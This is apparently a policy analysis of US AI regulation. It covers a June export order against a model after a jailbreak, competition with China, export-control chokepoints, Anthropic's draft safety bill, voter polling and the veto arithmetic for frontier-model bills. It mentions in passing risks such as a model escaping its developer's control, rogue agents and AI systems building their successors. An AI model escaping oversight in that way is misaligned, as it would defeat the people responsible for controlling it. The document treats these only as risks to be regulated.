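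On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force, urged companies to limit what agents may do, monitor them in real time and welcome independent testing. Because American prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it, the guidance gives companies a reason to adopt practices that the accord leaves voluntary.

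None of these measures changes who may use a named model, so none counts as similar to the June order.

### Rivalry with China

Trump's main objection to regulation is that it could make America lose its lead over China. "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser," he told technology executives in September (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

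Restricting American models may also drive customers to Chinese ones. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit in June that a sudden American shutdown would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies building on their products. The day after the order, according to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised its borderless access. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the order can have affected only the release's timing and advertising. Chinese models already had many users. In mid-2026 they handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many competing models. That figure probably overstates their share of overall use, because large companies often buy directly from an American developer.

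Rivalry with China can also be a reason to intervene. Lutnick justified the June order partly by citing the danger that Chinese military intelligence would use the models. Concern about China therefore discourages measures that slow American developers but encourages measures that keep foreigners from using those developers' best products.

The administration has not applied this reasoning consistently. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

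Foreign customers may not always be able to turn to China either. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discusses reports that Chinese regulators talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in the summer about limiting the transfer of model weights abroad. A proposal for new export controls followed. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. If it did, people would keep the models they had already downloaded but might not get the next ones.

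### Where export controls can still affect open-weight models

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the danger from open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. A developer is easiest to influence while it still needs something a government can withhold, and a hosting company is easier to supervise than a private user.

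| Point of control | What the US government could do | Where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and rented computing power | Refuse licences for chips, or for foreign data centres that serve Chinese developers | Developers may smuggle chips, use weaker ones or train more efficiently |
| Answers from closed American models | Penalise companies that copy a model by distillation | Copiers can pose as ordinary customers |
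| The decision to publish | Require an American developer to get permission | Foreign developers are out of reach, and American ones may claim free speech |
| Hosting | Restrict American cloud services that offer a foreign model | Anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy |
| Downloaded copies | Almost nothing | The files are already on other people's machines |

American politicians are interested in several of these points. Lau and colleagues say the proposed AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently stop Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Treasury Secretary Bessent has suggested sanctions over distillation. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects the new Congress to look closely at companies that host Chinese open-weight models.

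Chip controls work slowly. They may weaken the models that Chinese developers train next year, but they don't affect models already published. An essay in Just Security similarly argues that, in the rivalry as a whole, export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Once a dangerous model is in circulation, governments would have to protect its likely targets, for example by patching software and screening DNA orders.

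Open-weight models also limit how long it is useful to restrict a closed one. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, and found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. These are averages over many skills, and an open model could be further behind or closer in the particular skill that worries officials. But they suggest that restricting a closed model usually gives officials several months before an open one catches up. The existence of open-weight models is a strong objection to a restriction only when officials have no plan for using those months.

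### Users, party allies and judges

Early action and exemptions for trusted users can reduce resistance from businesses and security teams, but each public shutdown still gives customers a reason to switch to downloaded models, which Washington cannot shut down. Lawyers writing in National Law Review now tell companies that the legal restrictions on a model may matter as much as its capabilities, and a company that takes this seriously may make that switch. An official who expects to need the shutdown power again therefore has a reason to use it rarely.

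Republican resistance did not prevent the June order. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* joked that an administration that had spent two years mocking Biden's rules had "caught the AI safety bug". Lutnick did not need a vote in Congress, so the party's dislike of regulation mattered little. It matters much more for legislation, though Republicans in Congress are divided. In September, Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, according to a Semafor story cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Six days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the elections was essentially gone.

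Courts are also a greater obstacle to permanent rules than to emergency orders. Unlike the June order, a permanent licensing scheme for weights would last long enough for a judge to rule on a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include protections for speech. In the 1960s, the Supreme Court required film censorship schemes to provide quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. A licensing law for weights might need similar safeguards, which would make it much harder to abuse than Lutnick's letter, but also slower to use.

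### Companies and employees who want rules

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft would cover only companies that train very large models and have either AI revenue above $500 million a year or an AI research budget above $1 billion. These companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and submit to regular outside reviews.

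According to Baker Botts, the draft would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, near-term disaster that would cost over $1 billion or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Chemical weapons are not on that list, although Anthropic's own safety thresholds cover them. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend one.

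Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a further outline on 30 November. He suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor, and said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He opposes a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

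Some of the demand comes from outside the AI companies or from their employees. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon's resignation was a major reason for the Senate talks, according to LaCasse.

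Established companies may want regulation because it keeps competitors out. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans were good for business. People can likewise support the same AI law out of sincere concern or self-interest, and one company can have both motives.

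Anthropic's draft bill gives evidence of both. Its size thresholds would spare start-ups, which a company trying to keep out new competitors would have little reason to do. But the bill would also override some state laws, and another order against Anthropic like the one in June would have to go through a judge. By the company's account, the danger from the Fable 5 jailbreak was far below the proposed threshold, so the bill would probably have prevented the June order. A law could also help developers that want to slow down together, since plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring.

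Delaying a new model by six weeks is expensive when rivals keep working, which is some evidence that Amodei means what he says. An employee who resigns over the danger has even less to gain from a law that favours the company. But whether a rule is good doesn't depend on the motives of whoever proposes it. Legislators could reasonably accept Anthropic's clauses on testing and incident reports while looking harder at those that limit what the government may do to Anthropic.

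### What voters said

An NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called them a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. This wording combines two issues, so the result doesn't separate voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of rogue agents. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and WilmerHale lists jobs, utility bills and children's safety among the AI issues in the campaign. None of these concerns would by itself lead an official to restrict a model on security grounds.

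The chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Newsweek that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety (*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Few people would say they were against safety, so the result is weak evidence of which restrictions voters would accept or what they would give up for them.

Congress has so far responded mainly to concern about electricity. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a weak measure on consumers' electricity costs as the only action on AI that Congress could plausibly take before the elections. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect households from some data-centre costs. No bill on frontier models has got that far.

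### The bills and the president's veto

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. That is enough to pass many bills in the House, but most legislation in the Senate needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

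In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will lead Congress to pass lighter rules. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, sees a chance to persuade Trump because "he changes his mind every day."

The main proposals differ in who could stop a model and on what grounds.

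| Law or proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| Export law, as used in June | Commerce secretary, by letter | When officials see a danger to national security |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After certain catastrophic incidents |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk above set levels of damage or injury |
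| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the act itself | Advanced development pauses until a new department has staff and safety rules |

The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and emergency orders under the act could cover a developer's internal use of a model as well as the model's release. A June draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and to add audits where AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, Lau and colleagues report. Trahan may go ahead without him, but a veto-proof majority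 would be harder to reach without the bill's Republican author.

The superintelligence ban is even less likely to become law soon. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the ban would halt development of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, until the new department was ready. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Both versions were still in committee in the autumn.

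Some Republicans do want to work on AI safety. On 19 November Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, and two Democrats released an outline for a broad AI safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A new bipartisan caucus of more than two dozen House members plans to help write bills and assess AI incidents. Democrats have their own disputes. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose it because they want to keep the subject for themselves.

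Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature, so these are the most certain result of the elections. WilmerHale expects Democrats to examine how the Commerce Department handled exports, how the Pentagon uses AI and how developers test their models. These inquiries may force officials to publicly explain decisions like the June order, but they will not by themselves restrict a model.

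### Sudden orders or standing rules

Pressure on the government can lead to a sudden order under an old law or to standing rules under a new one. A sudden order is most likely when the danger seems urgent and concerns one or two hosted models, officials learn of it privately, and the developer has refused an informal request. To issue such an order, officials do not have to persuade the other party or say in advance what they would consider safe. But other developers then have to guess how to avoid a similar order.

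Standing rules need agreement among many more people. Repeated public incidents help, as does support from companies that would rather follow known rules than risk a surprise. Even broad agreement may not be enough, as the long wait for a national law on DNA screening shows. A measure has a better chance if supporters attach it to a bill that a president finds hard to block. House leaders of both parties want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and Congress overrode Trump's veto of an earlier defence bill in January 2021.

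In November, the chip restrictions gained support from a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that allegedly helped China obtain restricted chips. While Congress was still negotiating, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named firms. As in June, officials could use an existing power before legislators had agreed on a new one.

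Divided government makes orders and informal requests more likely than a strict new law while Trump is in office. He can veto a bill, and his commerce secretary can send a letter without asking Congress. More orders would strengthen the case for legislation, because even companies that dislike regulation may prefer it to unexplained shutdowns.

A new law would not necessarily end sudden orders. The FRONTIER Act would explicitly authorize the commerce secretary to issue them in cases of "imminent catastrophic risk," a much higher standard than the one Lutnick applied to Fable 5. But officials who could not meet that standard could still send a letter under export law, even to a developer that had followed every rule, unless Congress also limited that law's use.
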